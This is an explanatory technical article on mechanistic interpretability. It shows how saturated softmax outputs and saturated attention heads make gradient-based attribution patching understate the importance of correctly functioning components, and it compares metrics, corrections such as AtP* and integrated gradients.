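# Why correctly functioning components look unimportant to local sensitivity methods

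## Why does a confident, correct answer shrink the gradients behind it?

A neural network consists of many components, such as neurons and attention heads (which move information between words). On a given input, each component produces a number or a list of numbers, called its activation, which later components use. To find out how much a component matters to some behaviour, researchers choose a metric, a single number read from the network's output, and ask how it depends on that component.

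Activation patching is the direct test. It needs a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a matched contrast prompt, which does not. A language model should complete the clean prompt "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to" with "Mary". In the contrast prompt Mary gives the milk, so the right answer is "John". A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the other, and measures the change in the metric, known as the patch effect. This takes a separate run of the model, or forward pass, for each component.

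Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a very small change in that activation. One backward pass, a calculation that works back from the output, supplies the gradients for all components at once. Researchers use such scores to look for circuits, the subsets of components and connections that carry out a behaviour. But a gradient measures only local sensitivity. Where a function is saturated, meaning nearly flat around its current input, the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would ruin the answer.

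A confident answer is one source of this flatness. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next word, and a softmax turns those logits into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.999 on the clean prompt. No change inside the network, however large, can raise that probability by more than 0.001. A gradient measures the response to a very small change, so the gradient of this probability has to be tiny for every component.

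### The derivatives

Write z and p for the logit and probability of the right answer, and zⱼ and pⱼ for those of any other answer j. If S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, then p = e^z / S. The cross-entropy loss, which training pushes down, is

L = −log p = −z + log S.

Differentiating log S with respect to any one logit gives that answer's own probability. The term −z adds −1, for the right answer only. So

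∂L/∂z = p − 1, and ∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ.

Both fit one formula, pₖ − yₖ, where the target y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. The derivative of the probability follows in one more step, since p = e^(−L):

∂p/∂z = p(1 − p).

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through both derivations for image classifiers and warn that gradients taken after the softmax tend to vanish near saturation. The table gives the values for four levels of confidence. Its last column shows the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, for each probability when there are only two possible answers.

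| p | Loss, −log p | Loss gradient, p − 1 | Probability gradient, p(1 − p) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.511 | −0.4 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.01 | 0.0099 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000999 | 6.91 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the right answer's lead grows from 0.41 to 6.91, while the loss gradient shrinks 400-fold and the probability gradient about 240-fold. Together, the components contribute far more to the answer in the bottom row than in the top row, even though their gradients are much smaller there.

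The chain rule carries this shrinkage to every layer. For any activation a in the network, ∂L/∂a is the sum over all answers of (pₖ − yₖ) × ∂zₖ/∂a. When the model is confident and correct, every factor (pₖ − yₖ) is close to zero.

The loss and probability gradients differ sharply when the correct answer is unlikely. At p = 0.001 the loss gradient is −0.999, close to its largest possible size, while the probability gradient is back down to 0.000999. On the contrast prompt, where the model usually favours another answer, the loss gradient therefore still gives a usable signal and the probability gradient gives almost none. Log-probability is the loss with its sign reversed, so its gradient has the same size as the loss gradient. It is still a common choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores components by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability on the clean prompt, and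 warns that such scores are unreliable wherever the gradient is near zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also uses log-probability in its experiments.

A logit difference skips the last squashing step. If D = z − zⱼ for one chosen wrong answer j, its derivative is +1 with respect to the right logit and −1 with respect to the wrong one, whether p is 0.6 or 0.999. The difference is also easy to interpret, since *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that it equals the log-odds the model assigns between the two names.

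The opposite extreme is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers like it for patching because it compares the whole output before and after an intervention and needs no list of right and wrong answers. Its gradient is pₖ − yₖ, with the intact model's own probabilities as the target y. On the intact run, the prediction equals the target, so the gradient is exactly zero however confident the model is.

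Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) ran into this problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which introduced edge attribution patching, a version of attribution patching applied to the connections between components. KL divergence was the recommended metric for ACDC, an earlier automated method for finding circuits. Syed et al. reasoned that this divergence is never negative and equals zero without an intervention, so the intact run is a global minimum and all gradients vanish there. They used task-specific metrics instead, such as the logit difference. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, later made KL usable by averaging gradients over blends of the clean and contrast inputs, where the output differs from the intact run's.

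### On a single prompt the order survives

Small scores need not be wrong scores, and accounts of vanishing gradients often skip this. Suppose there are only two candidates, "Mary" and "John". The loss then depends on the rest of the network only through the logit difference, as L = log(1 + e^(−D)), and for any activation a

∂L/∂a = −(1 − p) × ∂D/∂a.

The factor 1 − p doesn't depend on the component. On that prompt, it is 0.001 for both the most and the least important attention heads. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so ranking components on one prompt by loss gradient gives the same list as ranking them by logit difference. The probability gradient also gives this list, because its factor, p(1 − p), is the same for every component too.

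High confidence shrinks the gradient for every word in a question, so it cannot by itself explain why one word ranks below another. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a reading-comprehension model the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The model was about 90% confident in its correct answer, but the input gradient ranked "Broncos", the word that identifies the team, last in the question. When the researchers deleted the word, the model kept its answer and its confidence (0.92 and 0.88 for the two ends of the answer span, against 0.90 and 0.89 before). The low score correctly showed that the model was not relying on the word, and the researchers attributed the fault to the model, which had learned to answer without reading the team's name.

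With more than two candidates the argument needs one amendment. Rearranging the chain rule gives

∂L/∂a = −(1 − p) × the weighted average of ∂(z − zⱼ)/∂a over all wrong answers j,

with weights pⱼ/(1 − p). The factor in front is still common to every component. What follows it is now a blend of logit differences, one for each wrong answer, in proportion to how likely the model thinks that answer is. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) has a related theorem for heat maps over images: a map computed after the softmax uses the differences between the target class's map and the maps of the other classes.

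The loss gradient and a logit difference against one chosen rival can rank components differently even on a single prompt. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "Mary", 0.08 to "the" and 0.02 to "John". One head lowers the logit of "John" by 2, and another lowers the logit of "the" by 1. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" gives these heads scores of 2 and 0, while the loss gradient gives them 0.04 and 0.08, reversing their order. Both rankings are valid because the heads suppress different tokens, and the two metrics weigh those tokens differently.

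### Averaging over prompts breaks it

Researchers seldom stop at one prompt. They average scores over dozens or hundreds, and each prompt then enters the average with its own factor.

In a simple example with two candidate answers, two components are each active on a different prompt, and removing either one takes away only its own contribution. Component A adds 6 to the logit difference on a prompt where the correct answer has probability p = 0.999. Component B adds 0.3 on a prompt where p = 0.6. The gradient score for the loss is the contribution times 1 − p, which is 6 × 0.001 = 0.006 for A and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for B, so B appears twenty times as important.

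Removing A lowers the logit difference from 6.91 to 0.91 and p to 0.71, and raises the loss from 0.001 to 0.339. Removing B lowers the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.11 and p to 0.53, and raises the loss from 0.511 to 0.642. The true increases in loss are about 0.34 for A and 0.13 for B, so A matters more than twice as much as B.

| | A, at p = 0.999 | B, at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit difference | 6 | 0.3 |
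| Loss: gradient score | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| Loss: true rise on removal | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Probability: gradient score | 0.006 | 0.072 |
| Probability: true fall on removal | 0.29 | 0.074 |
| KL divergence: gradient score | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence: true value on removal | 0.33 | 0.011 |

B's gradient scores for loss and probability are close to the truth, because the loss curve bends little over a step of 0.3. A's score is too small by a factor of more than fifty, because the slope 1 − p rises from 0.001 to 0.29 over the step and the gradient score applies the starting value to the whole distance. Removing the first three of A's six units raises the loss by only 0.019, while removing the last unit adds 0.20.

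Averaging over the two prompts halves all the numbers but keeps the reversal. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) takes the absolute value of each prompt's attribution score before averaging, so that positive and negative effects do not cancel. This precaution is sensible, but it does not help here because the problem is in the weights.

The size of this effect depends on how much confidence varies across the prompts. If p were 0.999 on all of them, the factor 1 − p would scale every component's average equally and leave their order unchanged. But even among near-certain answers the weights can differ widely, since a prompt with p = 0.99 has ten times the weight of one with p = 0.999. Suppose 99 prompts have p = 0.999 and one has p = 0.6. The 99 have a combined weight of 0.099, while the other has a weight of 0.4. Although the model answered all hundred prompts correctly, the one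 on which it was unsure has about 80% of the total weight in the average.

Frequent use partly offsets this effect. If A does its work on twenty confident prompts for every prompt that uses B, their summed gradient scores tie at 0.12, but the summed rise in loss is about fifty times larger for A. A component that the model uses all the time can therefore move back up the ranking, although its score will still badly understate its importance.

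Research on training has found the same imbalance. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) ranks training examples by the size of their gradients, and argues that under some simplifying assumptions this size is roughly the length of the error vector p − y. Examples that the network already gets confidently right therefore rank near the bottom. *Selective Output Smoothing Regularization* (2021) observes that low-probability samples overwhelm high-probability ones when the gradients are summed. This imbalance is mostly appropriate for training, since the network has little left to learn from an example it has mastered. Importance scores have a different purpose, however, and scores for individual weights often square the gradient, which makes the imbalance larger, as Liu and Chang (2026) show in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*.

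Dividing each prompt's loss scores by 1 − p before averaging corrects this distortion and takes little computation. With two candidates, the results are exactly the logit-difference scores. With many, they are gradients of the log-odds of the right answer against all the others combined, log(p/(1 − p)). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's outputs back to its training data, compares this log-odds objective with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes as 1 − p approaches zero, while the log-odds gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded away from zero.

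Another option is to scale each prompt's gradient to a fixed length, which removes any factor common to that prompt's whole gradient. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in one half of its importance score, which measures how well gradients from different prompts agree within a layer. The other half uses unscaled gradients and would keep that factor.

### Which metric to use

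There are also reasons besides gradients to use the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that it is a natural unit for a transformer, the architecture of current language models. Components add their outputs into a shared running total, and apart from a normalisation step the logit difference is a linear function of that total. A component can easily add 1 to a logit difference but not 20 percentage points to a probability, because its effect on the probability depends on what all the other components contribute. They note that the same increase of 2 in logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. By the formulas above, it raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but one of 0.99 only to 0.9986.

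Exact activation patching doesn't use gradients, but the squashing affects it too. The best evidence comes from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which varied the metric and the method of corruption to see which components stood out. One test ran GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, on sentences like the Mary and John prompt. Earlier work had found two attention heads in that model, 10.7 and 11.10, that work against the right name. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activation of one head at a time in a run on a contrast prompt, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

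The logit difference detected both heads, but probability missed head 11.10. On the contrast prompts, the original correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. The detection threshold was an effect of −0.027, close to that limit, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. Replacing all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones reduced the original name's probability to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while the logit difference could still detect both.

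They put clean activations into contrast prompts and left the reverse direction to later work. The formulas suggest a mirror-image effect in that direction, where even an exact test would show almost no effect on loss or probability from removing a component that works against a confident correct answer. On a clean prompt with p = 0.999, removing a head that subtracts 6 from the logit difference can lower the loss by at most 0.001, while removing a head that adds 6 raises it by 0.34.

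In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with contrasting names, changing the metric made them miss only one head. Probability and the logit difference gave equal counts for the four other kinds of head they counted in the same circuit. They also detected both opposing heads when they used KL divergence with exact patching, although KL divergence is useless as a gradient on the intact run.

The difference was larger in a test of factual recall on GPT-2 XL, a bigger model of the same family. They compared the total patching effect at the last word-piece of a subject's name with the effect at the middle pieces. The last piece had 4.33 times the effect when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead of a matched name, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last piece appeared to matter more by probability and the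 middle pieces appeared to matter more by logit difference. They recommend the logit difference and advise against probability because it can overlook components that hurt the answer.

One drawback of the logit difference is that someone has to choose a wrong answer to compare with the right one. "Mary" minus "John" leaves out any head that raises all names equally. Zhang and Nanda count that as an advantage, since such a head does not help to pick between the two people, but it is a loss for someone who wants to know why the model says "Mary" rather than "the". Some tasks also have no single natural wrong answer. When the task is to complete a year later than 1741, dozens of answers are right and dozens wrong, so Hanna and colleagues used a difference in summed probabilities, as they did in two more of their six tasks. Using probabilities brings the squashing back. Plain edge attribution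 patching fell furthest behind their averaged version on two of those three tasks. This fits the argument, though the tasks differ in many other ways and nobody held the task fixed while changing the metric.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can also raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model. On a contrast prompt, the model typically puts high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that moves the output closer to uniform makes that answer less likely and raises the difference. They advise looking at the two answers separately as well.

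Using the right answer's logit alone avoids having to choose a rival answer but creates a worse problem. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so two networks that behave identically near an input can have quite different logit gradients. Lerma and Lucas raise this objection and generally prefer scores taken after the softmax, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients. Their objection doesn't apply to a difference of two logits, because the added amount cancels.

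Probabilities are still useful, and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports them alongside logits. Logits reveal components that demote an answer, which can look the same as inactive components after the softmax. Probabilities make models with different logit scales comparable, and they distinguish a change specific to the answers of interest from a drift across the whole vocabulary.

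The choice of metric also affects which components count as important. Suppose component C adds 3 to the logit difference on the prompt with p = 0.999. Without C, the model still gives the right answer with probability 0.98, and the loss rises by only 0.019, compared with 0.13 for B. By logit difference, however, C is ten times as important as B. The change in loss when a component is actually removed is the better measure of what would go wrong if that component alone failed, while logit difference is better for finding which components built up the model's confidence. Gradients of the loss are a poor measure of either when prompts differ in confidence.

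Changing the metric fixes the shrinking gradient only at the final step of the computation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that its result bounds the log-odds gradient away from zero at the logits, and that extending this bound back into the network would require a further assumption about how the logits respond to earlier parts of the network. That assumption can fail because every attention head contains its own softmax, with the same derivative p(1 − p), and no choice of output metric can bypass it.

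## Why can an attention head that has found the right word look inactive?

Attention heads copy information from one position in a text to another. At every position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write out what happens next in three steps. For a position with query q:

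1. The head computes a score for each position j up to its own, sⱼ = q · kⱼ, where kⱼ is the key there. (Most models also divide by a constant.)
2. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ).
3. The head outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ.

Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies from there.

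Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model predicted "Sally". A small set of heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" and copied it forward, partly because the key at "Sally" marked the word as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that mark from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. The team's earlier method held the attention weights fixed, so its diagrams of the model's computation showed that "Sally" had been copied but not the keys' role in this. A gradient also comes close to treating the weights as fixed when a head puts almost all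 its weight on one word, because small changes then barely move the weights.

### One key and a sigmoid

Take a head at the second "Aunt". Let s be its score for "Sally", w its weight on "Sally", and R the sum of the exponentials of all its other scores. Then

w = e^s / (e^s + R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − log R))).

Replacing the key at "Sally" changes s but not R. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the softmax then becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Its input, s − log R, compares the score of "Sally" with the combined score of the other words. If there is only one other word, the input is the difference between the two scores. The slope of the curve is w(1 − w).

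If the lead is 8, the weight on "Sally" is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.000335. Suppose patching in a key from a contrast prompt about "Doctor Sally" lowers the lead to −2. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change of 10 and predicts that the weight will fall by 0.0034. The weight actually falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, so the estimate is about 260 times too small.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting leads, with the patch always ending at −2.

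| Lead before the patch | Weight | Slope | Estimated fall in weight | True fall in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 0.106 | 0.863 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.00247 | 0.020 | 0.878 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.000335 | 0.0034 | 0.880 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.0005 | 0.881 |

Above a lead of 4, the true fall hardly changes because the weight is already close to its ceiling, but the estimate keeps shrinking by a factor of five or six for every 2 added to the lead. The estimate therefore makes the right word's key look less important as the head attends more strongly to that word.

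For the effect on the metric M, let g be the gradient of M with respect to the weight on "Sally", and ḡ the average of the same gradient over the other words, in proportion to their weights. The formula that Edin and colleagues derive for the gradient of a score can then be written as

∂M/∂s = w(1 − w) × (g − ḡ).

The second factor measures how much attending to "Sally" instead of the other words helps. It is large in a useful head, but the first factor removes the signal however large the second one is. The second factor can also be near zero when a head spreads its weight over words with similar values, which is a separate problem.

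This is worse than the shrinkage at the output, which is the same for every component on a prompt. The factor w(1 − w) differs between heads, so it can change their ranking even on a single prompt. Suppose attending to the right word adds 3 units of logit difference in head A and 0.5 in head B. Patching a key lowers the right word's lead from 8 to −2 in A and from 0 to −2 in B. This reduces the logit difference by 2.64 through A and 0.19 through B, but the gradient estimates are 0.010 for A and 0.25 for B. A's key has 14 times the effect of B's, yet its estimate is 25 times smaller. These figures are already in logits, so measuring the logit difference instead of the loss does not help.

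### What stays visible

Saturation gives the head's queries and keys low scores, even though they determine which word it attends to. The value at "Sally" and the head's output can still have high scores. The output changes by w times any change in that value, and w is nearly 1, so the gradient reaches the value almost undiminished. Someone reading the scores would see that the head copies "Sally" but might conclude that its queries and keys have little to do with choosing that word.

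Saturation can also make earlier heads look inactive. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, earlier heads carry the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where later heads use it in their keys. If the later heads are saturated, almost no gradient reaches the earlier ones through those keys, so they can look inactive unless they affect the answer in some other way.

The same flatness affects queries, although the algebra is more complicated because replacing a query changes all the scores at once. *Echo* (2026), a paper on recalling information without attention's growing store of keys and values, gives the exact derivative of a head's output with respect to its query. Up to a constant factor, it is the covariance between the values and the keys, with each position weighted by its attention. When one position has nearly all the weight, this covariance approaches zero,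 and so does the derivative. An actual patch can still move the head's attention to a different word. In the prompt about Mary and John, changing who gives away the milk can change the query at the end of the sentence, and therefore which name a head attends to.

Some low scores for keys and queries are accurate. In that same prompt, the key at the first "Mary" comes before the point where the clean and contrast prompts diverge. Language models of this kind compute each position from the text up to that position, so the key is identical in both runs and patching it changes nothing. Kramár and colleagues mention that queries can also have negligible patch effects because the researcher chose two prompts on which the query does not differ. Zeros of this kind result from the choice of prompts, so even exact patching would produce them.

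### The gradient from the other run

At the other end of the sigmoid, where the lead is −2, the slope is 0.105, and multiplying by 10 gives an estimated rise of 1.05. That is impossible, because an attention weight can't change by more than 1, but it is only 19% above the true rise of 0.88. For the same two keys, the error is 260-fold or 19%, depending on which run supplies the gradient.

Papers differ on which run they take the gradient from. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean prompt and estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from the contrast prompt. Zhang and Wang describe the reverse, taking the gradient at the corrupted activation and estimating the effect of restoring the clean value. When a behaviour works reliably, heads are likely to attend strongly to the right word on the clean run, so gradients taken there are more prone to this error.

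Switching runs does not always fix the problem, because a head may attend just as strongly to a different word on the contrast prompt. If the right word's lead goes from 8 to −8, the sigmoid is flat at both ends, and the gradient at either end predicts a change of 0.005 when the true change is 0.999. Switching runs also changes what is tested. Patching a contrast activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the original activation, while patching a clean activation into the contrast run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. In the sigmoid example these are the same step in opposite directions, but in a full network the other keys, queries and values also differ between the runs, so the two effects may not match.

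The little evidence available doesn't support the switch either. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, Kramár and colleagues found that AtP*, their corrected version of attribution patching, looked notably worse when they patched clean activations into the contrast run, and they had no satisfactory explanation. AtP* already recomputes the attention softmax, so the result doesn't contradict the sigmoid argument, but it suggests that starting from the contrast run introduces other errors.

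As a compromise, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) take the gradient halfway between the two states in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a mathematical analysis of patching. For the step from 8 to −2, the halfway lead is 3 and the estimate is 0.45, about half the true change. For the step from 8 to −8, the estimate is 4, four times the true change. The slope at any single point is a poor summary of the curve because most of the rise happens within a narrow range.

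### Missed keys and queries in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues looked for these errors in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Their clean prompt named the city Barcelona and left the country for the model to fill in, and the contrast prompt did the same with Beijing. They treated the query, key, value and output of each head, at each position in the text, as separate components. They then compared each component's rank by exact activation patching with its rank by attribution patching.

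Many components with large patch effects had low attribution ranks, and these false negatives were concentrated among keys and queries. Patching many of them also greatly changed the head's attention weights. Saturation would produce this pattern, because the gradient on the clean run does little to predict such a large change in the weights. Confidence at the output is an unlikely explanation here, because all the ranks came from one prompt pair.

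A correlation between missed components and large attention changes could have another cause. Better evidence is that the number of false negatives fell sharply when the researchers changed only how the estimate treats the softmax. AtP* also includes GradDrop, which deals with effects that cancel each other, but on this prompt pair most of the improvement came from the softmax correction.

### The query-key correction

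Ordinary attribution patching replaces everything after the patched activation with a straight line. The correction computes the first step, the attention softmax, exactly and draws the straight line from there:

1. Run the contrast prompt and store its queries and keys.
2. Run the clean prompt and store its queries, keys and attention weights wⱼ. Then use one backward pass to find gⱼ = ∂M/∂wⱼ, the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
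3. For each query or key, compute the weights w′ⱼ that result when the contrast version replaces it and everything else in the head stays clean.
4. Estimate the patch effect as Σⱼ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ) × gⱼ. For a key, add up this quantity over all the positions whose queries use it.

In head A above, the weight on the right word falls by 0.88 and each unit of weight contributes 3, so the corrected estimate is a loss of 2.64. Plain attribution patching gives 0.010. The corrected estimate is exact if the rest of the network responds linearly.

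Step 3 takes little compute for queries, because one pass through the attention calculation, with contrast queries and clean keys, gives all the new weights. Keys take more, because each key affects the weights at every later position. In a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the obvious method handles T keys, up to T queries for each key and up to T weights for each query, so the work grows as T³.

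The sigmoid provides a shortcut. Changing one key changes one score per query, and the other weights keep their proportions to one another. The new weight w′ on that position therefore depends only on its old weight w and the change in its score, Δs:

log(w′/(1 − w′)) = log(w/(1 − w)) + Δs.

The contribution to the estimate from that query is then

(w′ − w)/(1 − w) × (g − Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ).

This takes one calculation per query-key pair, so the work grows only as T². In a saturated head, the formula divides by a very small number (0.0003 in the example), so Kramár and colleagues use logarithms to keep the arithmetic stable. Correcting all of a model's queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Plain attribution patching already takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while exact patching takes a separate forward pass for each component.

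The correction applies only to the queries and keys themselves. An earlier neuron or head that feeds information into a later head's key is still scored with an ordinary gradient, which has to pass through the later head's flat softmax. Scoring individual connections between components can avoid this problem, because the softmax can be recomputed for each connection that ends in a query or key. Kramár and colleagues explain how to do this and propose the same kind of correction for connections into neurons, whose activation functions also have flat regions.

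### How well the correction works

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by counting the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by exact patching. Plain attribution patching beat every other shortcut they tried, and AtP* improved on it. AtP* still missed some important components, but only a small minority. On the two single prompt pairs chosen for their simple circuits, it needed far fewer forward passes to find 90% of the top components than to find all of them. For effects averaged over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and the query-key correction without GradDrop for attention components, since averaging already reduces the cancellation that GradDrop addresses.

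These results are from 2024 and cover a narrow range of models and prompts. All the models were from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The tests used three single prompt pairs and two larger sets, of 120 and 100 pairs, built from templates. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on the one single pair made of unrelated passages, which is some evidence that it does not depend on carefully matched prompts.

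Kramár and colleagues also judged their estimates by rank and did not report how close the estimates were to the true effect sizes. Rank is enough if someone then patches the leading candidates one by one, as the researchers intended, but not if the estimate itself is used to measure a component's importance.

Zhang and Wang argue that corrections of this kind are incomplete, because most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network after the patched component. The correction does leave that error in place. But their evidence against local repairs comes from neurons, and they left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works with different units. The remedy they propose, which adds a term for the curvature of the metric at the starting point, also works poorly on a saturated softmax, because at a lead of 8 the sigmoid has almost no curvature as well as almost no slope.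 Adding the term raises the estimated fall in weight from 0.0034 to 0.020, which is still about 44 times too small. Zhang and Wang recommend splitting large patches into several steps, which would help here because later steps start from steeper parts of the curve.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) applied AtP* to Gemma-2-9B, a newer open model from Google, and checked the highest-ranked components by exact patching. All the components were neurons, so the test bears only on the other half of AtP*, not on the query-key correction. With the same number of exact checks, the remaining error on prompts like the one about Mary and John was 1.286% for AtP* and 1.292% for plain attribution patching. The differences on two other tasks were similarly small.

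Recomputing the softmax has also proved useful in a method for tracing which earlier components cause a head to attend to a given word. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight. They then remove them one at a time from the top, recomputing the weight after each removal, until it falls below a threshold. An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for the softmax. Between the two versions, the average number of connections in a traced circuit on prompts of the Mary and John type fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 354 to 147 in Pythia-160M.

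The linear stand-in made the opposite error from a saturated gradient, including components that did not matter. It used the scores before the softmax, which do not saturate. But a component that raises every word's score equally leaves the attention weights unchanged, however much it adds to the right word's score. Kamath and colleagues also explain scores rather than weights, and they acknowledge that their method does not directly explain the competition between positions that produces the final weights. It is unclear how much of the reduction in circuit size comes from the exact softmax, because Franco and colleagues also adopted a finer definition of what one component sends to another. They tested a circuit by checking whether removing the selected signals would turn the head's attention away from the word, which is a narrower test than checking whether the model would still give the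 right answer.

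## Do gradient-times-input and integrated gradients solve the problem?

The query-key correction deals with only one flat function, the attention softmax, but a network contains many others. Researchers studying image and DNA classifiers looked for a more general fix about ten years ago. They mostly scored inputs, such as pixels, but the same formulas apply to activations inside a network.

Gradient-times-input is the simplest candidate. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of what would happen if someone set the input to zero. For an input xᵢ and an output f,

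f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Gradient-times-input uses the tangent at the current input to estimate the effect of setting that input to zero. If the tangent is flat, the score is zero however large the input is. For f(x) = min(1, x) at x = 3, the slope and the score are both 0, but setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Attribution patching makes the same estimate with the contrast prompt's activation in place of zero, so it has the same weakness.

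The score can also be much too large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a neuron whose output is zero until its input passes 10 and then rises one for one with the input. At an input of 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but gradient-times-input gives the input a score of 10.1. Multiplying by the input accounts for its size and sign, and it made the 2016 paper's image maps much clearer, but the score is still zero wherever the gradient is zero.

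### Flat outputs in an image classifier

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) measured how common the flatness was in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier from Google. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network was using the background or the gradients were misleading, the researchers blacked out those regions and ran the image again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. The network had not needed the background, and in the blacked-out image most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera.

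They then took thirty random images and gradually brightened each one from black to its normal appearance, recording the probability of the top label. All thirty curves flattened, most of them by the time the image reached about a fifth of its normal brightness. Some flattened at probabilities well below 1, so the probability approaching 1 cannot fully explain the flattening. The logits and the activations in intermediate layers flattened as well, so using a logit as the metric would not have solved the problem in this network.

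This was surprising because saturated gradients are known to hinder training, yet Inception had trained well. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that an important feature has a usable gradient early in training and loses it only once the network has learned the feature adequately and the input lies far from the decision boundary. They did not track gradients during training to test this hypothesis, but it fits the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the right answer becomes more probable.

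They found similar curves in a small LSTM language model, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. As they scaled the vectors for the first ten words of a passage up from zero, the probability of the next word fluctuated and then leveled off before the vectors reached full size.

### Adding up gradients along a path

The brightness curves suggest looking at gradients where the output is still changing. Integrated gradients do this by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The derivation takes three steps:

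1. Move along the straight line x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1.
2. By the chain rule, the output F changes at the rate dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ.
3. Integrate both sides over α. The left side becomes F(x) − F(x′), and each term on the right becomes the score of one input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x(α).

The scores therefore sum to the change in output between the baseline and the actual input, a property called completeness. In practice, a program averages the gradients at a limited number of points along the line, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

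If only one quantity changes, completeness guarantees that its score equals the whole change in the output. In the earlier attention example, where the right word's lead went from 8 to −2, the gradient at the starting point predicted a fall of 0.0034 in the word's attention weight. The actual fall was 0.88, about 260 times larger. Averaging the gradients at five leads (7, 5, 3, 1 and −1) gives 0.089, and multiplying by the 10-point change in the lead gives 0.89, which is within about 1% of the actual fall.

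In the LSTM example, which has several inputs, the model assigned "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66, and negative scores for "the" and "shareholders" brought the four words' total down to 0.53. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the integrated gradients result because "than" often follows "more" in English. That is reasonable, but deleting "more" and measuring how the probability of "than" changes would be stronger evidence.

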